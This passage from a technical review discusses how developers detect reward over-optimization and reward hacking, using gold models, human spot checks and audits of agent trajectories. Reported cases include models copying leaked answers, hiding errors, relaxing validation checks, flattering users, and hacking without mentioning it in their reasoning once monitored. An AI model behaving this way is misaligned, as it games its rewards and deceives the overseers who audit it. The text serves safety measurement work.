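Developers can save expert time by storing outputs from every few steps and labeling most of them only if a later check finds a problem. If the experts find a shortcut at step 300 that was absent at step 200, labeling three more batches, each from the midpoint of the remaining range, would narrow the onset to a range of about 13 steps. The CHERRL researchers similarly advise human auditors to identify a candidate shortcut, measure its frequency at widely spaced checkpoints, and then read more closely where the frequency rises.

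Step counts do not transfer between experiments, because a step can cover more answers or make a larger change to the model. In a pilot run for *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), a study of how policies exploit reward models, the KL divergence had passed 4 before the first planned evaluation. A divergence of 4 is about as far as choosing the best of 150 answers would move the policy. The researchers then switched to evaluating every 10 steps. Before scheduling the experts, developers can track KL divergence and the proxy score in a short trial run to see how fast their own policy moves.

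### Predicting the onset before training

Deng and colleagues, whose recorded coding runs showed how much the timing of reward hacking varies, also tried to predict that timing. For each training prompt, their simulator, SimHack, stores the probabilities that the policy solves the problem correctly, exploits the loophole or does something else. At each simulated step, it draws a batch of answers and updates the probabilities for all the prompts, using rules fitted to real runs. Repeating the simulation gives a range of possible onset times, with onset defined as the point when half of the answers exploit the loophole.

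They fitted SimHack to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict the onset of hacking in a 4-billion-parameter model under eight training recipes. Its error in the median onset averaged 11.3%, about half that of an estimate from five real runs of the same recipe. Its ranking of the recipes had a correlation of 0.85 with the true order, compared with 0.67 for the estimate from real runs. Both methods had zero error on one recipe, probably because hacking never became dominant there, so their average errors on the other seven were slightly higher.

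The simulator also helped them choose the order of the training prompts. Four orders chosen with it delayed the onset of hacking by 96.6% on average compared with four standard ones, and slightly improved the rate of correct solutions before the onset. Starting with easy problems, a common practice, led to earlier hacking than many of the alternatives.

The early end of the predicted range is the most useful part for spot checks because it indicates when to start checking more often. But checks should begin well before the predicted onset, because half of the answers already exploit the loophole by that point. SimHack also requires earlier runs on the same prompts in which the loophole was known and a program could detect it, so it cannot forecast a loophole that nobody has found.

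### Where a gold model differs from people

A proxy trained on a gold model's labels learns some of that model's biases, and no gap appears when both make the same mistake. Gao and colleagues list this correlation between reward models as one reason their results might not transfer to real training. Their gold and proxy models also shared the GPT-3 architecture. Raychev and colleagues took both their gold judge and their proxies from the Qwen3 family. Both papers' curves may therefore understate the gap that people would find.

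The gold scores are also least certain late in training, when the policy's outputs least resemble the gold model's training data. Raychev and colleagues trained their gold judge on stories ranked by votes on Reddit, and it agreed with 79% of held-out rankings. They point out that this does not establish how well it judges stories from a heavily optimized policy. A limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive overall. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* averaged two gold reward models and compared the results with judges from five model families. The results agreed in direction, which makes an error peculiar to one gold model less likely but does not rule out an error shared by all the models.

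The gold model must also be more capable than the proxy. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) replaced its 8-billion-parameter gold model with GPT-4.1 Nano when it moved to larger policies and proxies. A developer whose proxy is already one of the strongest models available therefore has no obvious gold model to use.

Human experts disagree, whereas a fixed reward model gives the same answer the same score every time. Coste and colleagues simulated disagreement by reversing 25% of the labels used to train the proxies, but they still drew their curves with noise-free gold scores. In CHERRL, two of the researchers graded answers from 24 training steps. Their scores differed from the clean judge's by 0.095 on average, which is close to the gap of 0.10 in the middle threshold for onset. Random errors of this size would average out over many answers,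 but a consistent bias would not.

A gold model can also produce more scores than any team of experts could. Wolf and colleagues evaluated each policy on 2,000 prompts every 300 steps for 6,000 steps in each of four rounds, usually with eight repetitions, which comes to about 1.3 million gold scores for a single method. The smooth curves in these papers show how quality changes when measurement error is negligible. A spot check with 200 labels would detect only the largest changes.

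The design also cannot show what happens when a policy learns to fool human judges, because it treats the gold model's score as the real target. A policy that learned to make false claims convincing to experts would count as over-optimized only if the gold model penalized those claims. Gao and colleagues also considered their models too weak to manipulate the reward deliberately, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could.

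## Experiments where people judged policies at several stages of training

The experiments with gold models do not show whether people would see the same rise and fall in quality. Four projects from 2020 to 2023 tested this by having people judge policies at several degrees of optimization. In two of them, people's preference for the policy's outputs rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept rising. In the third, people's ratings rose by less than the reward model predicted. In the fourth, some ratings fell, partly because the developers had changed their instructions to the judges.

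### Summaries under different KL penalties

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained OpenAI models to summarize Reddit posts. Labelers chose the better of two summaries, one by a policy and one by the post's author. To vary the degree of optimization, the researchers trained separate policies against the same 1.3-billion-parameter reward model with different KL penalties, so each point on their curve is the end of a different run, not a checkpoint from a single run. Penalty weights of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 led to KL divergences of 3.8, 9.4 and 19, and one policy reached 250.

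Light optimization improved the summaries. With stronger optimization, labelers preferred the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually their preferences became anti-correlated with its predictions. The policy at a divergence of 250 wrote long, poor summaries with many quirks, although they still gave the rough gist of the post.

The error bars on the curve show one standard error. The number of labels behind each point may be similar to the numbers in the training data for the team's next reward model, which include 981 comparisons with the authors' summaries for the policy at a divergence of 3.8, 215 for the one at 9.4 and 208 for the one at 19. If so, the standard errors near an even split would be 1.6, 3.4 and 3.5 percentage points. The 95% interval for the difference between the last two policies would then be almost ±10 points, so the labels could show a large fall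 but not locate the peak.

Labelers' standards can also shift during a project. To detect this, Stiennon and colleagues had labelers in most batches compare summaries from an unchanged baseline model with those written by the posts' authors. The baseline's win rate stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the labelers had not become stricter or more lenient. Developers can include the same control in a spot check.

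Reward model accuracy needs a similar control. A 6.7-billion-parameter reward model agreed with labelers on 70% of pairs of summaries from a model trained only on examples, but on 62% of pairs from a policy trained with human feedback. The drop may reflect harder pairs rather than drift, because the labelers also agreed with each other less often on the second set (60% compared with 71%, though the 60% has a standard error of 6 points).

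### Four Elo curves from one training run

Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare snapshots from the training of their final 52-billion-parameter models. Each worker talked with two snapshots at once, chose the better reply at each turn and continued the conversation. The researchers converted these choices into Elo ratings, on which a snapshot with a 400-point lead has odds of 10 to 1 that its reply is preferred. Differences in preference-model scores also predict these odds, so a one-point difference in score corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

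To find out why the crowdworkers' ratings rose by so much less than the preference model predicted, Bai and colleagues drew four curves:

| Curve | Conversations | How the rating is calculated |
|---|---|---|
| Naive prediction | Held-out prompts | Average preference-model score |
| Mean score | Crowdworkers' conversations | Average preference-model score |
| Ranking | Crowdworkers' conversations | A win for whichever reply the preference model scores higher |
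| Crowdworker preferences | Crowdworkers' conversations | A win for whichever reply the worker chose |

Each curve differs from the one above it in one way. The drop from the naive prediction to the mean score measures the effect of using different conversations. The drop from the mean score to the ranking measures how much the preference model overestimates the size of the improvement, and the drop from the ranking to the crowdworkers' preferences measures how much it favors the wrong replies.

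Suppose crowdworkers compare an early and a late snapshot over 100 turns. The preference model scores the late snapshot's reply 3 points higher on 60 turns and 1 point lower on the other 40. The late snapshot's average lead is 1.4 points, or 243 Elo points, which implies a win rate of 80%. But it scores higher on only 60% of turns, which implies a lead of 70 Elo points. If the workers also prefer it 60% of the time, the scores are miscalibrated but the overall ranking is right. If they prefer it only 50% of the time, the ranking also favors the late snapshot too often.

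In the real data, the mean-score and ranking curves hardly differed, so exaggerated scores were not the main problem. A significant part of the discrepancy came from the difference in conversations. On the held-out prompts, the policy wrote only the last reply in a conversation that other models had produced, whereas in the crowdworker tests the two snapshots wrote all the replies. A developer who compared the training log's scores directly with the crowdworkers' verdicts would have mistaken some of this effect for reward hacking. Spot checks avoid this problem if the proxy and the experts judge the same outputs.

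The remaining difference between the ranking and the crowdworkers' preferences is harder to interpret because people's choices are noisy. In the invented example, suppose the late snapshot's reply is better on 60 turns, and the preference model always identifies the better reply but workers do so only 70% of the time. Workers would then choose the late snapshot on 54% of turns, a lead of 28 Elo points instead of 70. Errors can also cancel out, since the preference model and the workers could each choose the late snapshot 60 times but on different turns. Comparing their choices turn by turn would reveal these disagreements.

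Bai and colleagues point out another possible cause, which is that Elo ratings and reward scores place all policies on a single scale. If one snapshot leads a second by 2 points and the second leads a third by 2, the scores imply that the first leads the third by 4 and would win 98% of comparisons against it. People may prefer the first less strongly than that, even if both 2-point leads are accurate.

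### When the instructions change

Human ratings can fall because the developers now want something different. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic researchers compared models trained on human feedback about harmlessness with models trained on feedback from a language model. Crowdworkers made 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness across 24 snapshots from these runs.

If the comparisons were independent and spread evenly over closely matched snapshots, the difference between two ratings would have a standard error of 16 to 18 Elo points. The smallest detectable lead would then be about 35 points, or a 55% win rate. The real errors were probably larger, because workers made several choices in each conversation. For comparison, *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) used 500 human comparisons for each pair of models and found that a difference of 22 Elo points in harmlessness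 was only just significant.

The harmlessness ratings of two kinds of policy fell late in training. One kind was trained only to be helpful and had probably become more willing to help with dangerous requests. The other was trained to be both helpful and harmless, so its decline is more surprising. The researchers suspect that this policy was increasingly answering sensitive questions with stock refusals. When they collected its training data, they had asked workers to choose the more harmless reply, which favored refusals. For the new tests, they told workers to choose between similarly harmless replies by preferring the one that engaged with the question and explained the harm.

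An automatic harmfulness score, trained on people's ratings from 0 to 4, showed this policy becoming steadily *less* harmful over the same period. Both results can be correct because they measure different things. The reward model still rewarded what the earlier labelers had asked for. Developers who revise their instructions should have experts label one old checkpoint under both versions to separate the effect of the instructions from drift.

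The policies trained on a language model's feedback got very good harmlessness ratings. When over-trained, however, they sometimes added reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to hostile prompts. Comparisons alone can miss this habit, because one such reply may look kind and the repetition is obvious only to someone who reads many of them.

### Human and simulated judges side by side

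*AlpacaFarm* (2023) ran the same training methods with human and simulated judges. Crowdworkers gave preferences on answers to 10,000 instructions, as did 13 simulated annotators, which were language models with different prompts. The study reversed 25% of the simulated training labels at random to imitate human inconsistency. It then trained reward models on each set of labels and optimized 7-billion-parameter policies against them, using reinforcement learning, best-of-n sampling and a method that trains on best-of-n answers. Judges compared the policies' answers to 805 instructions with those of an older OpenAI model.

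With human labels throughout, the win rate rose and then fell as the policies earned higher rewards. The same pattern appeared with the 13 noisy simulated annotators. When the researchers used a single GPT-4 prompt for both training and evaluation, they saw no decline and would have concluded that they could safely optimize for much longer. Yet GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, so agreement on ordinary answers is not enough to show that a model can replace human judges in this kind of experiment.

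The researchers suggest that human inconsistency makes the reward model worse, which leads to over-optimization. In a further test that supports this, people preferred the answers of a policy trained on GPT-4's consistent labels 50% of the time, compared with 43% for a policy trained on the noisy simulated labels. But people judged only one checkpoint of each policy, so the test does not show whether they would have rated the GPT-4-trained policy lower later in training.

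The policy trained on noisy labels also shows that simulated judges can be misleading about a single policy. According to the simulated judges, training raised its win rate from 37% to 47%, but people gave the starting model 44% and the trained policy 43%. The simulated win rate therefore rose by about 11 points relative to the human one. The simulated judges were much better at ranking training methods, with a rank correlation of 0.98 between simulated and human results.

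With 805 instructions, the standard error of each human win rate was about 1.7 points, so a fall of less than 5 points between two policies could easily be due to chance. Human judges gave best-of-16 sampling a win rate of 51% and best-of-1,024 sampling 50.7%. Choosing from 64 times as many answers brought no measurable benefit, but these two figures alone don't show a decline.

### Llama 2-Chat

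Meta collected far more human labels when it trained its chatbot Llama 2-Chat in 2023, but it used few of them to compare successive policies. In one check, three annotators rated the quality of each answer from 1 to 7, using separate test sets for helpfulness and safety. Answers with higher ratings had higher average reward scores, and Meta concluded that its reward models were well calibrated overall. The check does not show whether this relation changed as training continued.

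Meta also held out 1,000 examples from each batch of preference labels, in which annotators had chosen the better of two answers. It collected 14 batches, roughly one a week, and drew answers from newer versions of the policy as they became available. On the combined test sets, the final helpfulness reward model matched the annotators' choices 63% of the time, and the safety reward model 64.5% of the time. For pairs in which annotators called one answer significantly better, the figures were 81% and 94%. For nearly equal pairs, both were about 55%.

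Separate results for each batch could have served as spot checks, since 1,000 examples give a standard error of about 1.5 points. But the share of nearly equal pairs grew as the policy improved, so a fair comparison between batches would have to use pairs with the same rating.

Meta tracked progress between versions with its reward models and GPT-4, and had people evaluate only major versions. GPT-4 gave the latest version a win rate of more than 60% against ChatGPT. In a test with about 4,000 prompts and three human raters per prompt, the largest model won 36% of its comparisons with ChatGPT and tied 31.5%, which is about 52% if a tie counts as half a win. The two tests used different prompts, so the difference only roughly indicates GPT-4's bias.

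Meta saw no divergence between its own reward models and a more general one trained on public data, and suggested that regular retraining might be preventing it. This check compared two automatic scores, so it could miss errors they share. Retraining also did not fully prevent over-optimization in simulations by Wolf and colleagues.

### Why recent studies use other judges

No known study from 2025 or 2026 repeats these measurements on reasoning models, rubric rewards or agents. One reason is that human evaluation is expensive and too slow to give timely scores during training, as *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) notes. That paper instead used GPT-4o to compare checkpoints and converted the results into Elo ratings. Anthropic's *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) had already used a preference model to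 score the policies' traits throughout training, while crowdworkers compared the trained models for helpfulness and harmlessness.

A model judge can detect over-optimization in some settings. *RePO* (2025) used GPT-4 win rates to test a method that filters its training data, and found that quality rose with moderate filtering and fell when the filter became too strict. The *AlpacaFarm* result is still a reason to compare such judges with human judgments on heavily optimized outputs.

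For some tasks, a program can measure the outcome directly. *CriticHack* (2026) studied robot policies whose success rate rose during optimization while one kind of failure also became more common. The researchers read both rates from the simulator, so they didn't need people to judge the policies.

Recent studies that include human judges can have very small samples. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026), a study of reward hacking in image generators, used 30 prompts for its human comparisons, and one of the paper's authors was the only judge. With 30 labels, the 95% interval for a win rate near 50% is about ±18 percentage points. Textbook advice also focuses on the end of training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends evaluating the final system with held-out human judgments.

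### Comparison with the simulated experiments

The main finding of the simulated experiments holds with human judges, who saw quality rise and then fall on both summaries and general instructions. Stiennon and colleagues also found that people rated best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning similarly at the same average reward, although reinforcement learning moved the policy further from its starting point. Gao and colleagues later found much the same pattern with a gold model.

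Human judgments also support the benefit of fresh labels. Bai and colleagues trained two policies with the same settings and the same amount of preference data, about 44,000 comparisons each. One policy's comparisons all came from early models. The other's came in equal parts from early models, best-of-n sampling and policies that had already been through reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers clearly preferred snapshots from the run with mixed data. The improvement therefore came from the kind of outputs that people had labeled, not from the number of labels.

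The exact shape of the curve has much weaker support. Gao and colleagues could fit formulas to smooth curves, but the human studies measured only a handful of policies, with substantial sampling error. Stiennon and colleagues had people judge best-of-n summaries chosen by three reward models and by ROUGE, an older measure of word overlap. Quality peaked earlier and lower with ROUGE than with the reward models, but three reward models are too few to test how the peak moves with model size and the amount of data. None of these studies collected human labels often enough during training to show how quickly people would notice a shortcut like those in CHERRL.

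### Effects on training

Most of these checks came too late to change the run they measured. Stiennon and colleagues tested finished policies that they had trained against an earlier version of their reward model. Bai and colleagues retrained their reward models and policies roughly every week, but on a regular schedule rather than when a measured gap reached some limit.

The labels were still useful for later training. Stiennon and colleagues included about 12,000 comparisons involving three of their policies in the data for their next reward model. Bai and colleagues showed crowdworkers several snapshots at once, so they could also use the labels they collected for training to see which snapshots people preferred. Meta similarly included answers from both the new and the previous version in each round of annotation, so comparing the versions took almost no extra effort.

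Reading outputs led Meta to correct at least one problem. The third version of Llama 2-Chat trained with human feedback was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. Meta had trained it only on answers sampled from the version before it. For later versions, Meta added the best answers from all earlier ones and reported that this solved the problem.

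## What audits of real training runs and agent work have found

The studies described so far were designed as experiments. Evidence from working systems is less controlled because developers choose what to audit and publish, and they seldom repeat a training run for comparison. In one well-documented case, a few experts' judgments conflicted with a large amount of user data, and the developers relied on the user data.

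### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

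OpenAI's automatic evaluations before release generally looked good, including those that tested behavior. In an A/B test with a small number of users, their ratings, side-by-side choices and usage suggested that they liked the new version. Internal experts also talked with the model, as they do before each launch. Some said its behavior "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. None of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, and no evaluation in the release process measured it, although staff had discussed the risk for a while.

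OpenAI released the update despite a few subjective warnings, because its test results were good and the users in the test had responded well. It later called that decision wrong. The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

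The user test was a weak check on this update because the test and the reward both used thumbs-up ratings. A model that had learned to please the people rating it would do well on both. Testing more users would have made the result more precise but would not have removed that bias.

A common way to combine two estimates is to weight each by one over its squared standard error. Suppose the user test has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points and an expert comparison has one of 5 points. The expert comparison then gets 0.4% of the weight. But these weights are appropriate only if both estimates are unbiased. If the user test might also be off by about 10 points because users and experts value different things, its total error is about 10 points, and the expert comparison should get 80% of the weight.

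OpenAI describes the experts' testing as free conversation guided by judgment and taste, so their warnings were not a strict spot check. It does not report the number of testers, answers or complaints. Asking the experts whether each answer was sycophantic would have produced a figure to compare with the test results. If an update raises the share of sycophantic answers from 10% to 25%, for example, about 100 expert labels from each version give an 80% chance of detecting the change. But open-ended testing can find problems that nobody has thought to ask about.

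OpenAI first responded by refining its training techniques and standing instructions to steer the model away from sycophancy. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to let problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality block a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the user tests look good. OpenAI said it would give spot checks and interactive testing more weight when deciding whether to launch, and might let volunteers try some updates early.

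One case cannot show how much to trust such warnings. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and it has not said how often testers had doubts about an update that turned out well. The public learned of the testers' doubts about this update because the release failed. If developers recorded each tester's verdict before every launch, they could work out how often the warnings were right.

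### Code that passes its tests

Software allows a more direct measurement of the proxy–gold gap. Developers often train coding agents by rewarding them for passing tests, and a project's maintainers can judge whether they would accept the same code. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has compared these two measures in two studies.

*Research Update: Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Its code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time, but reviewers found none of it ready to merge into the project. The main functionality often worked correctly, and the usual problems were missing tests, poor formatting and low code quality. Because only about seven solutions passed the tests, the true acceptance rate for passing solutions could still be as high as 35%, even though none was accepted.

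*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports a much larger audit, in which four active maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 code changes that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified tasks. The maintainers decided whether to accept each change and, if not, whether the main reason was that it did not do what the task required, broke other code or fell short on quality.

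The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. They accepted only 68% of these, so a rejection doesn't always mean the code is bad. METR therefore divided each agent's acceptance rate by 68%, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were on average about 24 percentage points lower than the automatic ones. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

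The adjustment adds uncertainty because the maintainers' baseline comes from just 47 human-written changes. Its 95% interval runs from 54% to 80%, so a raw rate of 34% could correspond to a corrected rate anywhere from 43% to 63%. Dividing by the baseline is the Rogan–Gladen correction with f, the acceptance rate for bad code, set to zero. If maintainers accepted 10% of bad changes, the corrected rate would be 41% instead of 50%.

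The agents also had only one attempt at each task. A human programmer would normally revise the code after comments from the maintainers, so METR doesn't treat the gap as a fixed limit on what the agents can do. The gap also doesn't measure reward hacking, since code can pass its tests legitimately and still be unpleasant to maintain. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and newer ones may do better. METR found weaker evidence that the maintainers' scores rose more slowly than the automatic scores from one agent to the next, which would mean the gap was growing.

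Both studies measured a gap, but neither followed a single model through training, so they don't show when it arose. A developer could use the second study's design at each checkpoint, keeping the human-written changes as a fixed control, as Stiennon and colleagues did with baseline summaries.

### Four confirmed cases in 4,352 trajectories

Developers who train agents have published audits of their own runs, but humans seem to have done little of the judging. For example, *Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work* (2026) describes how the Accio Team audited Occamy-1.0, its 35-billion-parameter model for office work such as updating customer records. The team audited whole trajectories, which are records of everything an agent read, wrote and did while attempting a task.

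The team first used fixed rules to search each trajectory for signs of tampering and for oddities such as a high reward for very little work. A reviewer then considered the trajectory in the context of its task, and a second reviewer independently examined every suspicious case. Finally, the team compared high-risk verdicts with the agent's raw actions and the grader's evidence. It confirmed a case only if it could link a specific action to manipulation of the evaluation. If evidence was missing, the case remained "unknown for human review".

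That phrase is the only mention of people in the description of the method. The team does not say whether the earlier reviewers were people or models, or how many cases were left unknown, so the result is not a rate based on gold labels.

The latest audit confirmed four cases of reward hacking in 4,352 trajectories, or 0.09%. If the trajectories were independent, the exact 95% interval would run from 0.025% to 0.235%. But all four cases came from repeated attempts at one task, so they are closer to one observation than to four. If agents attempted each task 16 times, there were 272 tasks, and one hackable task in 272 is 0.4%, with an exact 95% interval from about 0.01% to 2.0%. If 2% of tasks were hackable and agents exploited them in a quarter of their attempts, as they did here, about 0.5% of trajectories would contain a hack, which is twice the upper limit of the interval that assumes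 independence.

Both intervals account only for sampling error, not for hacks that the rules and reviewers missed. If they missed half of all hacks, the true rate would be twice the confirmed rate. To estimate how many were missed, experts would have to read a random sample of the trajectories that the audit cleared. If they found no hacks in 300 of them, the rate of missed hacks could still be as high as 1%, about 11 times the confirmed rate.

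The audits were more informative about causes. During training, some agents found answers in grading files that the system exposed too early, or found the source dataset and its reference answers on public websites. Some tasks were impossible. One kind asked the agent to interpret images through a service it could not use, and plausible made-up answers sometimes earned a reward. Another task required a tool that didn't work, but an agent could still succeed by reading the database behind it. A filter that selects training tasks by success rate may keep such a task because it appears solvable, and training will then reinforce the exploit.

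The Accio Team concluded that reward hacking at this model size came mainly from faulty tasks and grading systems, not from strategic deception by the model. Four cases from one task fit that explanation, but an audit that confirms only hacks with a clear trail of evidence would be expected to find such cases whatever else the model was doing.

### Auditing throughout a run

Xiaomi kept auditing while it trained MiMo-V2.6, a pair of models with 310 billion and about 1 trillion parameters. According to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a common shortcut in early experiments was to look up the answer. An agent asked to fix a bug in an old version of a program would install a newer version and copy the published fix. The tests would then pass, although the agent had not worked out the fix itself.

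Before training, Xiaomi restricted network access and removed leftover files that could reveal solutions. It then had a separate "hack agent" search each task environment for remaining exploits, fixed what the agent found, and repeated this until the agent found nothing. Xiaomi also ran a check structured like an expert spot check, but with a model in place of the expert. A coding agent attempted each coding task four times, and an auditing agent judged the solutions independently and compared its verdicts with the test results.

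Each step of Xiaomi's main training run used 16 attempts at each of 1,568 prompts, or about 25,000 trajectories. Xiaomi regularly audited trajectories offline. For many coding tasks, a grader that could inspect code and run tests also compared the attempts during training. When the grader confirmed that an agent had relied on a leaked or outside answer, it set the reward for that attempt to zero. The logged share of confirmed hacks stayed below 2% throughout the run for both models.

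The grader is itself a trained model, and Xiaomi's description of the audits mentions no human reviewers. Xiaomi also does not report how often experts agreed with the grader, so the number of missed hacks is unknown. Even a share just under 2% would come to about 500 trajectories in a single step if it applied to all of them.

The grader's coverage was also limited because it compared attempts only when some had passed and others had failed. It would not have examined a task on which every attempt copied the answer. Xiaomi dropped groups with identical outcomes from training, so such a task would not have reinforced the shortcut, but the hacks might have gone uncounted. The definition of a confirmed hack covered only outside or leaked answers. For both reasons, comparing the 2% with Occamy's 0.09% does not show that MiMo cheated more.

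The published curve covers only the final run, after Xiaomi had cleaned up the environments. There was no matching run without the safeguards, so the low share could be due to the cleanup, the grader, the examples of corrected behavior Xiaomi had added earlier, or cases the grader missed. The grader also helped set the reward, so, like the Auditor described earlier, it was not an independent check.

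Xiaomi compared training with and without the online grader in a smaller experiment on coding tasks alone. Without the grader, the policy's attempts grew rapidly longer and the pass rate became hard to improve. Separate audits of the code from a maintainer's point of view found that this policy increasingly hid errors, relaxed validation checks and changed settings to suit the evaluation. The policy trained with the grader tended to write smaller, more precise changes. Xiaomi gives no rates for these faults and does not say whether people did the audits. Still, the comparison suggests that training on tests alone can widen the kind of gap METR measured, even when no agent copies an answer.

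### When a penalty reaches the written reasoning

A penalty can hide the behavior it is meant to prevent. Reasoning models write out their thoughts before they answer, and auditors often read these thoughts for signs of cheating. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the thoughts too. They give this as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

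In its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), Google analyzed a small existing training run that was not part of any production model. It tracked solution features associated with reward hacking and, separately, hacking-related terms in the model's language. Over the run, the suspicious features became 26% more common, while the terms became 61% less common. The share of hacks that the model committed without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Cheng (2026) quotes the main passage on these measurements in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

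Suppose the suspicious features track the true number of hacks, and set that number at 100 at the start. The percentages then imply:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned by the model | 89 | 80 |
| Silent | 11 | 46 |

The number of silent hacks, those the model did not mention, roughly quadrupled. Total hacks rose by 26%, but an auditor who recognized a hack only when the model mentioned it would have seen a fall of about 10%. An auditor who counted hacking-related terms would have seen a fall of 61%. The two declines can differ because a model may mention a shortcut several times, or mention one without taking it.

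Google also had a comparison run, which most of these audits lack. That run was similar, but the grader could no longer see the model's thoughts, and the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's view that pressure on the thoughts caused the drop. But the evidence comes from only two small runs and relies on indirect signs of hacking. Legitimate solutions can also have suspicious features, and the list of features may miss new kinds of shortcuts.

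The same pressure could affect MiMo-V2.6, because its grader punished confirmed hacks, but the agent would have to hide its actions as well as its purpose. Downloading a newer version of a program, for example, leaves a command in the record even if the agent never mentions why it did so. In a spot check, experts should therefore judge the solution and the agent's actions before they read its explanation. If they then record separately whether the explanation mentioned the shortcut, they can measure the share of hacks that go unmentioned, provided they find enough hacks. With 50 confirmed hacks at each of two checkpoints, a rise in that share from 11% to 36% would be about three standard errors.

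## Rater disagreement and the smallest gap that can be measured

The earlier calculations treated every expert label as correct, but experts who judge the same output often disagree. If two experts agree on 73% of comparisons, detecting a given change takes at least twice as many labels as in those calculations. Developers can measure disagreement and allow for it, but mistakes that all the experts share are harder to deal with because they can't be detected from the labels.

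### Random error, different standards and shared error

An expert's label can differ from the target for three reasons:

label = target + shared error + the expert's own standard + random error

Random error includes lapses such as misreading an answer. An expert's own standard is a stable difference from other experts, such as being stricter about missing sources. Shared error affects everyone, for example when no expert can tell that a source is invented. If R experts divide n labels equally, the variance of the average label is:

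variance = (variance of standards) / R + (remaining variance) / n

More labels reduce only the part divided by n, and reducing the other part takes more experts. Neither more labels nor more experts reduce shared error, which does not appear in the formula because it shifts every label the same way.

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analyzed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether a chatbot's answer met a given criterion. Stable differences in leniency accounted for only 2.4% of the variance in the labels, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 6.6 percentage points in the physicians' pass rates. Even this matters when there are few raters. If five such physicians provide 200 labels, leniency contributes a standard error of 2.9 points and everything else contributes 3.0, so the combined standard error is 4.2. For the same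 number of labels, it is 7.2 points with one physician and 3.3 with 20.

If the same experts label the same share of outputs at both checkpoints, stable differences between them cancel out of the estimated drift but remain in the estimated size of the gap.

### How random errors shrink a change

Suppose each expert picks the better of two answers with probability q, and the experts err independently. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

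agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

If they agree 73% of the time, each is right about 84% of the time. When the true win rate is w, the experts' labels give:

observed win rate = (1 − q) + (2q − 1) × w

Random errors multiply any change in the win rate by 2q − 1, where q is the probability that a label is correct. This factor equals √(2 × agreement − 1). At 73% agreement it is 0.68, so a true fall of 10 points appears as 6.8 points, and detecting it takes about 2.2 times as many labels (1/0.68²).

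The last column below gives the noise floor, which here means the smallest true change that developers have an 80% chance of detecting with 200 labels per checkpoint. The figures assume fresh prompts and a win rate near 50%.

| Agreement between two experts | Accuracy of each | A 10-point fall appears as | Labels needed, relative to perfect labels | Smallest detectable change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
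| 100% | 100% | 10 points | 1 | 14 points |
| 90% | 95% | 8.9 points | 1.25 | 16 points |
| 73% | 84% | 6.8 points | 2.2 | 21 points |
| 60% | 72% | 4.5 points | 5 | 31 points |
| 53% | 62% | 2.4 points | 17 | 57 points |

These accuracy figures are upper limits. If half of the comparisons are obvious and the experts can only guess on the rest, they agree 75% of the time. The formula then gives an accuracy of 85%, but the true figure is 75%.

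The noise floor can also rise during training. If agreement fell from 71% to 60%, as it did among Stiennon and colleagues' labelers, measuring the same gap would take roughly twice as many labels. Reusing prompts across checkpoints also saves fewer labels than it would if the labels were perfect, because an expert's random errors do not repeat. At 73% agreement, a true correlation of 0.5 between checkpoints appears as about 0.23 in the labels.

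More labels make the observed win rate more precise but don't correct its bias toward 50%. In the invented run, the experts' win rates were 64% at the fourth checkpoint and 62% at the fifth. If those experts agreed 73% of the time, the formula gives true win rates of about 71% and 68%. The gaps shrink from 10 and 18 points to about 3 and 12, while the drift changes only from 8 points to 9. But this correction isn't always appropriate. A reward model trained on equally noisy human choices learns to predict those choices, so its predicted win rates are also too close to 50%, and it is fairer to compare them with the uncorrected labels.

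### Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

Researchers often report agreement with a statistic that allows for chance. Cohen's kappa uses two quantities, which *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI that acts in the physical world, calls p_o and p_e. The first is the share of outputs on which two raters agree. The second is the agreement to expect if each rater gave the same number of yes and no labels as before, but at random:

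κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

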